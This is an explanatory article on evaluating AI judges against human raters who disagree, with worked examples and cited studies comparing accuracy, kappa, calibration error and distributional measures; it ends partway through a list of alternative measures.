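# Accuracy, calibration error and KL divergence for scoring AI judges against human raters who disagree

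## Judges, raters and ratings that form a distribution

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other systems in place of human raters. A company that wants to know whether its new chatbot answers better than the old one could pay people to read several thousand replies, or it could send them to an AI judge with written instructions on what to look for, which is far cheaper. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes using AI judges as the default way to assess text at scale, including in content moderation, recruitment and scientific peer review. Judges also supply feedback for training other models, so a judge's faults can end up in those models.

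Judging has two common forms. In single-output grading, the judge reads a prompt and one response and gives a rating, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a yes or no on whether the response is helpful. In pairwise comparison, it reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one or, if the instructions allow it, declares a tie. An item is whatever receives one rating, which is a single response in single-output grading and a pair in pairwise comparison.

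An AI judge's ratings are useful only to the extent that they match the ratings people would give, and judges differ from people in known ways. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, list a preference for longer responses, overly generous scores and sensitivity to the order in which two responses appear. They also point out that these tendencies are faults only if human raters don't share them. If human raters also prefer longer responses, removing that preference from the judge makes its ratings less like theirs. Validating a judge therefore means comparing its ratings with human ratings of the same items.

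That would be simple if everyone gave an item the same rating, but even experts often disagree. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites SummEval, a collection of news article summaries, where the first round of expert rating had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.413. On that scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When raters disagree, the human answer to an item is a distribution over ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues, for example, score judges against human ratings by accuracy, calibration error and KL divergence.

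### From five ratings to a distribution

Suppose five people rate the helpfulness of one reply from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4. Each of these is an individual label. The majority label, meaning the most frequent rating, is 4. Dividing the counts by five turns the ratings into shares: 0.2 for a rating of 3, 0.6 for a 4, 0.2 for a 5, and zero for 1 and 2. These shares are the observed human distribution. For an item with m raters,

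observed share of rating k = (number of raters who gave k) / m

A reply that got five 4s would have the same majority label as this one, even though its raters all agreed. On a yes/no question, the share of raters who answered yes gives the whole distribution, because the rest answered no.

The observed shares estimate the human distribution, which is the probability, for one item, that a rater drawn at random from the chosen population gives each rating. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for pairs, as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response B. The distribution depends on the population, so nurses and patients might well split differently over a reply about medication, and that difference would not be a measurement error.

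The observed share of a label is right on average, and its variance is proportional to 1/m, but it still varies a lot when m is five. If 60% of the population would say yes to a yes/no item, the share of yes among five raters has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Observed shares of 0.4 and 0.8 are both common, and the majority label is no in 32% of such panels. Lyu and colleagues point to a similar problem in practice with ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset with 100 new labels per example for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The new majority label differed from the original one for 25% of the examples from one source collection and 32% of those from another. The dataset's makers had selected these subsets, so the rates may not hold for ordinary items.

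Human raters disagree partly because they make careless mistakes, partly because some items or instructions can be read in more than one way, and partly because they hold different views. Li and colleagues stress that qualified raters differ systematically in how they define a problem, interpret evidence and apply their values. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier studies in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* and attribute most disagreement to such systematic causes, including ambiguity, and less of it to carelessness.

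### Getting a distribution out of a judge

Most evaluation pipelines take a single rating from the judge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* that this overlooks the diversity of human evaluations and loses information. Evaluators can instead obtain a judge distribution, which is the probability the judge assigns to each rating of an item. They can read it from the model's token probabilities, estimate it by sampling many answers, or ask the judge to write it down.

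**Token probabilities.** A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends where the rating should come, we can read the probabilities of "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" directly. They usually add up to a little less than one, because other tokens have some probability too, so Lyu and colleagues divide each by their sum. Several tokens can express yes, such as "yes" and "Yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all of them and divides by the total for yes and no together. If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.60, the no tokens 0.15 and everything else 0.25, the judge's probability of yes is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. The printed verdict loses most of this information, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both normally produce a yes.

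Using only a judge's most probable rating, the mode, can lose information needed to choose between two responses. Suppose a judge grades them separately, giving one a 0.55 probability of a 4 and 0.45 of a 5, and the other 0.55 of a 4 and 0.45 of a 3. The mode is 4 for both, so they tie, but the means, with each rating weighted by its probability, are 4.45 and 3.55. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode and the mean across four judges and several prompt formats, on two benchmarks where people had marked the better response. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, graded responses one at a time on a nine-point scale without written reasoning, its score on RewardBench rose from 72.2% with the mode to 79.3% with the mean. Much of this gain came from the 35% of RewardBench pairs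 that tied under the mode, where the mean picked the right response 69% of the time.

So the spread of a judge's probabilities carries information about which response is better. The 92 cases can't show whether that spread resembles the spread among people, because every pair in them had a single agreed winner. There is some reason to doubt that it does. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), drawing on earlier work, describes token probabilities as usually much sharper than human opinion, with most of the probability on a few answers.

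A judge's token probabilities may also be unavailable. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned none, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was switched on. Even when the probabilities were available, they could still be useless. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini return its verdicts in a structured data format on three public benchmarks, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999, which makes the judge's distribution practically a single verdict.

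**Why one chain of reasoning is not enough.** Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a rating. The rating token then depends on the reasoning that precedes it as well as on the item. Say that a judge, faced with a particular reply, writes in 60% of runs a chain of reasoning that dwells on how complete the reply is, after which its probability of yes is 0.98. In the other 40% it notices a factual slip, and its probability of yes is 0.03. Over all runs the judge says yes with probability

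0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60

Yet anyone who reads the token probabilities after one run will see 0.98 or 0.03, and never anything near 0.60. Maia Polo and colleagues call this a bias toward the ratings that fit the particular chain. What one wants is the probability averaged over every chain r that the judge might write:

P(rating k | item) = Σᵣ P(rating k | item, r) × P(r | item)

Nobody can list all possible chains, but sampling can estimate the sum over them. Running the judge many times from the start draws each chain with probability P(r | item), so the average over runs approaches the sum. Repeating the run helps only if the chains can vary. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, every run should produce the same chain.

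Wang and colleagues measured how much a single chain of thought narrows the judge's distribution of ratings. Their judges wrote a brief explanation under greedy decoding and then gave a rating. When GPT-4o graded single responses on RewardBench, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of its distribution was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it. The spread shrank in all twelve comparisons they report for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

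The usual remedy is to have the judge reason and rate m times and use the share of each rating as its probability, as one does with human raters. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, sample repeatedly in this way and consider the whole pattern of votes, since a narrow split means something different from a strong consensus. Sampling also works when token probabilities are unavailable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses token probabilities for answers on a five-point scale when the provider exposes them, and ten samples when it does not.

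An AI judge can give the same response different ratings when asked repeatedly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times, and one rating in five, often more, differed from that judge's most frequent rating for the response. The amount of variation depends partly on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model draws from them. At temperature 1, the model draws from its unchanged probabilities. The paper's ten ratings were drawn at temperature 0.7, which favours the likelier tokens, so they probably vary less than ratings drawn from the unchanged probabilities would.

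Counting sampled ratings is imprecise when there are few samples, just as a small panel of people is. For the judge in the example above, whose true probability is 0.60, the share from ten samples has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A hundred samples reduce that to 0.05 but cost ten times as much. Small samples also often miss rare ratings. A rating with probability 0.05 doesn't appear in 60% of sets of ten. To avoid probabilities of zero, Maia Polo and colleagues add a small constant such as 0.01 to every probability and then rescale.

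**Stated probabilities.** The judge can also write out the distribution, for instance "1: 10%, 2: 15%" and so on up the scale. This takes one run and needs no special access. Li and colleagues have their judge end its answer with one number, the probability that response B is better. The judge generates this number as ordinary text, so it may not match the model's token probabilities or how often the judge would choose B in repeated runs.

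Ni and colleagues compared stated probabilities with counts from ten sampled answers in 120 matched settings, covering hate speech, emotion in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On randomly drawn items, the stated probabilities were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of settings. They were also better at tracking which items people disagreed about in 95.0% of settings. Counting was usually better at predicting the majority label. Differences in the prompts explain at least part of these results. For the stated probabilities, the researchers asked what proportion of annotators would give the positive label; for the counts, they asked each time for the most likely human label. A judge that correctly estimated a 60 to 40 split should answer the second question with the majority label all ten times, so the count would show no disagreement. A judge distribution therefore depends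 on the wording of the question as well as on the method of reading the answer. A judge's confidence in its own verdict is also a different quantity from its forecast of how people will split, though both are numbers between 0 and 1.

### Four items and four judges

This example is small enough to work out accuracy, calibration error and KL divergence by hand. People answer a yes/no question, such as whether a reply is helpful, about four items. The table shows the share of people who say yes to each item and the probability of yes that each of four invented judges gives it.

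| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Matching judge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Overconfident judge | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Constant judge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Near judge | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Each of the four items represents a large group of replies, and the groups are equal in size. For every reply in item A's group, 90% of the population would say yes. A judge gives a single probability to all the replies in a group. The shares in the top row are the human distribution across the whole population, so they don't contain the error that comes with small panels.

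The matching judge reproduces that distribution exactly. The overconfident judge always favors the majority's answer and is nearly certain each time, much like a token reading taken after a single chain of reasoning. The constant judge gives 0.6 for every item, which is the average of the four human shares. The near judge is off by 0.05 on items A, B and D and by 0.12 on item C, where its 0.48 falls just below one half.

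## Accuracy and why it misleads when raters disagree

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's most probable rating equals a reference label. When raters disagree, the evaluator has to choose that label, and the usual choice is the majority label. Write ŷᵢ for the judge's most probable rating of item i and yᵢ for the majority label. Over n items,

accuracy against the majority = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

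where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The alternative is to compare the judge's rating with every individual label. If item i has mᵢ raters, and rater j gave it the rating yᵢⱼ,

accuracy against individuals = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢⱼ]

The inner average is the observed share of raters who gave the same rating as the judge. If the judge and three of five raters chose a 4, the judge scores 0.6 for that item, whereas the majority formula would give it 1. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) builds a test on this second formula. The test leaves out one rater at a time, then scores both the judge and that rater against the remaining raters. The judge passes if it does as well as at least half of the raters, with some allowance for the higher cost of human raters.

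Both formulas use only ŷᵢ, so changing a judge's probabilities does not change its accuracy if the top rating for every item stays the same. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when accuracy is the score, the optimal judge in their test predicts the majority vote, so predicting how people split as well would not raise its score.

### Ceilings in the four-item example

The matching judge gives exactly the human probabilities, so any score below 100% is due to the reference label. Most of the population says yes to items A, B and C and no to item D. The matching judge gives the same answers, so it scores 100% against the true majority.

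Now suppose only one person, chosen at random, rates each reply. The matching judge agrees with that person with probability 0.9 on item A, 0.7 on B, 0.6 on C and 0.8 on D, which averages 75%. No judge can expect to do better, because the matching judge already gives the likelier answer on every item.

With five raters per reply, the panel's majority matches the population's majority 99% of the time on item A, 84% on B, 68% on C and 94% on D. The matching judge is marked wrong whenever the two majorities differ, so the ceiling on accuracy is the average of these figures, about 86%. Adding raters raises the ceiling slowly, and even a panel of 101 gets item C wrong about 2% of the time.

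| Accuracy against | True majority | Majority of five raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| Overconfident judge | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| Constant judge | 75% | 64% | 60% |
| Near judge | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Another human rater | 75% | 71% | 65% |

The matching and overconfident judges tie in every column, although the overconfident judge is 99% sure of a yes on item C, where 40% of people say no. The near judge stays close to the human shares on every item, yet against the true majority it ties with the constant judge, which gives every item the same answer. Its narrow miss on item C counts as much as the constant judge's mistake on item D, where 80% of people disagree with it. Scoring against individual labels penalizes the near miss less, because getting item C wrong lowers the score on that item from 0.6 to 0.4, while getting item D wrong lowers it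 from 0.8 to 0.2.

The bottom row is for a new person drawn from the same population. Against a panel of five, this person scores 71% and the matching judge 86%. The judge scores higher because it always gives the most common answer, while a person sometimes disagrees with the majority. The judge has no better insight into the replies, which complicates any claim that a judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

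Something like these ceilings shows up in real scores. Calderon and colleagues report the accuracy of GPT-4o against the majority vote on five tasks with fixed categories, along with how often two human raters agreed:

| Task | Two raters agree | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Comparison of two chatbot conversations | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 0.69 | 0.63 |
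| Framing of climate articles | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The accuracy of 0.38 on the word task is close to the 0.39 reached by the best of the six models tested. The task has 16 categories, and two people agree on it only a third of the time. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so comparing the five can't prove that human disagreement determines the score, but it does show how little an accuracy figure means without the human agreement rate beside it.

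The number of rating options also affects accuracy. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. On turns where the winning label had only two of the five votes, the judge's agreement with that label was 0.34 on a graded scale and 0.755 with binary ratings.

### Majority labels that change with the panel

ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 new labels per item, provides the best evidence on how much a majority label depends on who happened to vote. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built it for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* by relabelling 1,514 items from the SNLI dataset and 1,599 from MNLI. Each item pairs a context with a statement, and the rater decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction)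 or neither (neutral). To limit careless answers, they made raters pass a test on easy items first, mixed more easy items into the task, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on these later items fell below 75%.

Nie and colleagues selected the SNLI and MNLI items mentioned earlier because only three of the five original raters had agreed on each. The majority label changed on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each. The figures for the full sets are minimums because the other items got no new labels. In a third set, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a story, the label changed on 10.6% of items. Those items were not selected for disagreement, and each had only one original label.

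One SNLI item pairs a description of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral. If 7% of people favour entailment, it will be the majority choice in a panel of five about 3 times in 1,000, so this is bound to happen somewhere in a set of 10,000. The two groups of raters may also have differed. Another item pairs a description of a person gliding under a huge parachute with the statement that the person is falling to safety. The new raters split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so there is no majority label for a judge to match.

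A little algebra shows why three-to-two labels are so fragile. Take a yes/no item on which a share p of the population holds the more common view, and suppose a panel of five has split three to two. The probability that the panel's majority is also the population's is

p³(1 − p)² / [p³(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)³] = p

If 60% of people hold the common view, the recorded label matches it 60% of the time, so a judge that always gave that view would score only 60% on such items.

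Nie and colleagues measured a ceiling of this kind by having a second, separate group of 100 people label 200 items from each set. The second group's majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, but matched the original five-person labels on only 77.5% and 66%. RoBERTa-large, a language model trained for this task, scored 67% against the original MNLI labels and 64% against the first group's. The model is therefore about as accurate as the second group's majority when scored against the original labels, but 22 points less accurate when scored against the first group's. The human figures have a standard error of about 3 points, far too small to explain that gap.

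Accuracy was also a poor guide to which models had captured the split among raters. DistilBERT, the least accurate of nine models on both sets, had the lowest KL divergence from the human distribution, so its probabilities were closest to the human shares by that measure.

Unstable labels also make rankings unstable. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) considers ranking AI systems by majority labels, then ranking them again with a random subset of the raters. If a single vote decided an item's label, dropping that voter can change the label, which can change the order of two systems with close scores. The paper's argument concerns systems that people rate, but it also applies to judges ranked by accuracy. An evaluator can check for this by ranking the judges again with different subsets of the raters and counting how often their order changes.

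### Ratings with two peaks

On a longer rating scale, the majority label may not even indicate what most people think, whereas in the cases so far it did, apart from sampling error. Suppose people rate a joke's offensiveness from 1 to 5, and 45% of the population choose 1, 10% choose 3 and 45% choose 5. The most frequent rating in a panel of five is 1 in 41% of panels and 5 in another 41%, and nearly all the remaining panels tie. The reference label is therefore close to a coin toss between the two ends of the scale.

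Because accuracy counts only a judge's most probable rating, two judges with almost the same distribution can get opposite scores. Suppose one judge gives a probability of 0.46 to a rating of 1 and 0.44 to a 5, the other gives 0.44 to a 1 and 0.46 to a 5, and both give 0.10 to a 3. If the panel's most common rating is 1 or 5, one judge is marked correct and the other is marked wrong, with a prediction at the opposite end of the scale.

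Averaging the ratings doesn't help much, because no single rating describes this item well. The mean is 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.45 × 5 = 3, and the median is also 3. A judge that answers 3 has the smallest expected squared error but agrees with only 10% of individual raters. If it answers 1 instead, it agrees with 45% of them but is four points away from another 45%.

Such items do occur. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) discusses offensiveness ratings that cluster at both ends of the scale, for example on political satire, where people disagree about what counts as offensive. The paper uses a polarization index that runs from 0, when no two ratings lie at opposite ends, to 1, when the ratings are split evenly between the two ends. Variance alone can't identify these items, since a single wide peak also has a large variance. An evaluator with enough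 ratings per item could use such an index to find the items where a majority label makes no sense.

### How disagreement flatters a weak judge

Noisy reference labels are a problem because they lower a strong judge's score more than a weak judge's. If two people disagree about a yes/no item, either answer matches exactly one of them, so an expert can do no better than a coin toss on that item.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, looked for this effect in real judges. In one comparison, they used about 10,000 MNLI items with five human labels each. They sampled the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, 20 times per item and took its most frequent answer. They used Krippendorff's alpha to compare that answer with the human majority and to compare the human raters with each other. Then they split the items by how many of the five people chose the majority label.

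| MNLI items | Share of items | Humans with each other (alpha) | Judge with human majority (alpha) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

On the items where all five people gave the same answer, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time. In the top row, it seems to agree with the majority about as well as people agree with each other, but its apparent advantage comes entirely from the items on which people disagreed. On SNLI, the same judge missed 20% of the unanimous items.

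The human column should be read with caution. The researchers chose the items by how much humans agreed, so human agreement is 1.00 on the unanimous items and low on the contested ones. The comparison is also uneven, because individuals are compared with each other but the judge is compared with a majority, which is easier to match. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured that difference with three coders per text and found that language models generally agreed more with the coders' majority than with individual coders. A judge can therefore come out slightly ahead of human agreement without any illusion, though the 11% is harder to explain this way.

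A fairer comparison would score people who were not on the panel, as a later study by some of the same researchers did. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five radiologists label 500 chest X-rays, then scored three other radiologists and several AI models against the majority label. The models were diagnosing images rather than judging another system's output, but the scoring is the same. When asked whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the three radiologists agreed with the majority on 98% of the unanimous images, and Gemini 3 did on 72%. On images where the panel had split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. The gap shrank from 26 points to 5, though only 50 images had split the panel this way.

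Averaged over all the findings on the X-rays, the outside radiologists' accuracy fell from 95% on unanimous cases to 63% on three-to-two splits. The paper explains this with a model in which an expert picks the majority answer with a probability equal to the share of experts who hold it. If that share is 0.6 on every item, the expert has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of getting at least 80 of 100 items right. If it is 0.9, the chance is 99%. The model describes a typical expert and doesn't set a limit on a judge's accuracy, because a judge that always gives the majority answer can score higher, as the matching judge does.

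When human raters barely agree, even random answers can pass a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes such a test, with a margin that widens as human disagreement grows. In simulations, a language model that answered at random never passed when the coefficient of human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. The paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

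### Why kappa does not repair this

Researchers often respond to doubts about accuracy by correcting it for chance. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the people each kept their overall rates of yes and no but matched them to items at random. Kappa fixes one problem in the running example, where the constant judge and the near judge had the same accuracy against the true majority. The constant judge says yes to everything and people say yes to three items out of four, so pₑ and pₒ are both 0.75 and kappa is 0. The near judge gets a kappa of 0.5.

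But kappa still depends only on the judge's top rating, so the matching and overconfident judges both get 1. Kappa also still has a ceiling when the judge is scored against one rater per reply. The matching judge can't be improved, yet its pₒ of 0.75 and pₑ of 0.55 give a kappa of 0.44, which many readers would call mediocre. The alphas in the MNLI table were already corrected for chance, and they still made the judge look as good as people. Elangovan and colleagues object more basically that these coefficients were designed for interchangeable human raters whose mistakes are partly random, while a judge tends to repeat the same mistake each time.

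Kappa can also mislead, because it can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. Suppose two raters each say yes to 97 of 100 items and no to three, and no item gets a no from both. They agree on 94% of the items, but kappa is slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, since its validation sets are deliberately skewed.

A large gap between accuracy and kappa isn't always due to chance agreement, either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51, and every other judge showed a similar gap. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but its accuracy figure leaves out the items that people called ties. If both numbers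 described the same items, chance agreement (pₑ) would have to be 0.69, whereas the balanced mix of A, B and tie that the paper describes would give about 0.33. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the ties.

### Where accuracy is the right measure

Rater disagreement matters much less when an item has a correct answer. If one of two responses solves a maths problem and the other doesn't, a rater who prefers the wrong one has made a mistake, and the evaluator can take the reference label from the solution instead of a vote. Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labelled for objective correctness. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 78.8% to 85.1% on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 were less than a point apart on MT-Bench but scored 66% and 96% on JudgeBench. The two benchmarks differ in more than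 human agreement, but accuracy clearly can separate judges when items have correct answers.

Accuracy also suits uses that need one decision per item, such as a moderation filter that must either block a post or let it through. Accuracy against individual labels is then the probability that a randomly chosen rater would have made the same decision as the judge. It is easy to interpret, too. Being right on 83 items out of 100 needs less explanation than a kappa of 0.51.

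Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement, and they supplement agreement scores with a distance between human and machine rating distributions. Accuracy on unanimous items is the first number to look at, because rater disagreement is least likely to explain the judge's errors there. If people outside the panel have rated the same items, their score belongs next to the judge's.

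Even for a single decision, the top rating is enough only if the decision depends on which answer is most common. Suppose the filter should block a post once 20% of readers would find it abusive. A judge that correctly predicts the majority on every post could still let through one that 40% of readers find abusive. To apply this rule, the filter has to use the judge's probabilities, and accuracy doesn't measure whether those are right. The version of calibration that compares the judge's confidence with the majority label isn't enough either, because the rule depends on the share of readers who object.

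## Calibration error, its reference label and its estimation

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of people's labels. For example, among all the replies to which it gives a 0.7 probability of yes, 70% of the labels should be yes. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the label frequencies. A moderation filter with a 20% threshold needs a calibrated judge because a probability of 20% has to correspond to one reader in five.

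A single yes can't confirm or refute a probability of 0.7, so calibration is always defined over groups of items that got the same probability. Definitions differ in how they form those groups.

### Three definitions of a calibrated judge

Confidence calibration looks only at the judge's top rating. Write ŷ(x) for the most probable rating of item x, and c(x) for the probability the judge gives it, which is the judge's confidence. With Y as the reference label, the judge is confidence-calibrated if, for every value c,

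P(Y = ŷ(X) | c(X) = c) = c

When a confidence-calibrated judge is 80% sure of its verdict, the label agrees with it 80% of the time, counting yes and no verdicts together. Errors on the two kinds of verdict can therefore cancel. Suppose a judge gives yes a probability of 0.8 on half the replies and 0.2 on the other half, while the labels are yes 90% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second. Its confidence is always 0.8. Its verdict matches 90% of labels in the first half and 70% in the second, or 80% overall. The judge is perfectly confidence-calibrated, yet it understates the probability of yes by 0.1 in both halves.

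Class-wise calibration checks each rating in turn. If pₖ(x) is the probability the judge gives to rating k, then for every rating k and every value p,

P(Y = k | pₖ(X) = p) = p

The judge above fails this test by 0.1. Maia Polo and colleagues use the class-wise definition to score AI judges. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) explain in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* why the less likely answers matter. If a diagnostic system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, a doctor needs the 10% to be right as well.

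Full multi-class calibration groups items by the judge's whole distribution. For every rating k and every distribution q,

P(Y = k | p(X) = q) = q_k

On a yes/no question, this is the same as class-wise calibration, because the probability of yes determines the probability of no. With three or more possible ratings, it is stricter. In the table below, a judge predicts which of two responses people prefer, for three equally large groups of response pairs.

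| | Judge: A / tie / B | People: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Group 2 | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Group 3 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 |

The judge gives response A a probability of 0.3 in groups 1 and 2, where people choose A 40% and 20% of the time, an average of 30%. The averages also match for ties and for B, so the judge is class-wise calibrated although all three of its distributions are wrong. A test of full calibration would detect this, but it requires many items with the same predicted distribution, which are rare on a five-point scale.

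### Expected calibration error, step by step

Even a single probability seldom repeats exactly, so evaluators sort similar values into bins. The usual estimate of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

1. For each item, record the judge's top rating and its confidence.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, often 10 or 15, and put each item in the bin that contains its confidence.
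3. In each bin, compute the average confidence and the share of labels that equal the judge's top rating.
4. Take the absolute difference between those two numbers.
5. Average the differences over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of items.

With n items in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |agreement in b − average confidence in b|

If several people rated each item, step 3 uses the share of raters who chose the judge's top rating instead of the single label. The estimate is not really an expectation, and Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the first E in ECE as "estimated".

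The overconfident judge from the four-item example has a confidence of 0.99 on every reply, since a 0.01 probability of yes is a 0.99 probability of no. All the replies therefore fall in the top bin. The judge's accuracy against individual labels is 75%, so its calibration error against them is 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24.

Some papers, including Kumar and colleagues', square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. The near judge's error is 0.0675 with absolute gaps and 0.074 with squared ones, so it matters which version a paper reports.

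### The reference label decides the result

The same four judges get very different calibration errors depending on the label used in step 3. The figures below assume unlimited replies, so they contain no sampling error.

| Calibration error against | True majority | Majority of five raters | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Overconfident judge | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
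| Constant judge | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Near judge | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.0675 |

The matching judge has 100% accuracy against the true majority, but its average confidence is only 75%. Its calibration error of 0.25 equals the average share of people who disagree with the majority. The overconfident judge has confidence near 100% and an error of 0.01. When the judges are scored against individual labels instead, the matching judge has the lower error.

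The middle column is harder to interpret. Noise in five-person majorities lowers agreement and brings the scores of the matching and overconfident judges close together. The constant judge does best only because its fixed 0.6 is close to 0.64, the rate at which it happens to match such panels. Adding two raters to each panel would change every number in the column, even with the same judges.

Research on AI judges uses both kinds of label. Li and colleagues train judges to predict the share of raters who prefer a response, but they follow convention and reduce the shares to majority labels before computing ECE, leaving out ties. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash played various personas to produce ten ratings per pair. One untrained judge, Gemma-2-9B, reasoned before stating a probability and had an ECE of 0.087, compared with 0.088 for a version trained to match the shares. Training did not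 improve ECE, but it reduced the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the shares from 0.107 to 0.076. The two measures also have different formulas, so the labels may not explain the whole contrast.

Maia Polo and colleagues instead compare their judges with the recorded human label. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous models, that label is one user's choice. The two papers' calibration errors therefore can't be compared with each other.

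### The argument against measuring calibration at all

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that a classifier that predicts the human distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. Such an oracle always gives the majority label as its top rating, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree. It therefore has a calibration error when measured against the majority label, and it could remove that error only by claiming more certainty than people have. The paper concludes that agreement with the majority is a bad target for calibration.

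They tested this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. For each item, the oracle's probabilities were the observed shares of each label among the 100 collected. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the task and then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the labels by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 flattens every distribution without changing which label is most probable.

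| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Class-wise error against the majority | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Items with the human order of labels | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy gap | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average distance to the human distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

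The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, and scaled RoBERTa's is nearly perfect. Class-wise error gives the same order, so checking every label does not help as long as the reference is still the majority label.

The last three rows are the measures Baan and colleagues propose instead. All of them compare the model with people item by item, so they need no bins:

- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order as people do, from most to least common.
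- The entropy error is the entropy of the model's distribution minus that of the human one. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero when all the probability is on one label. The table shows the average size of this error, ignoring its sign.
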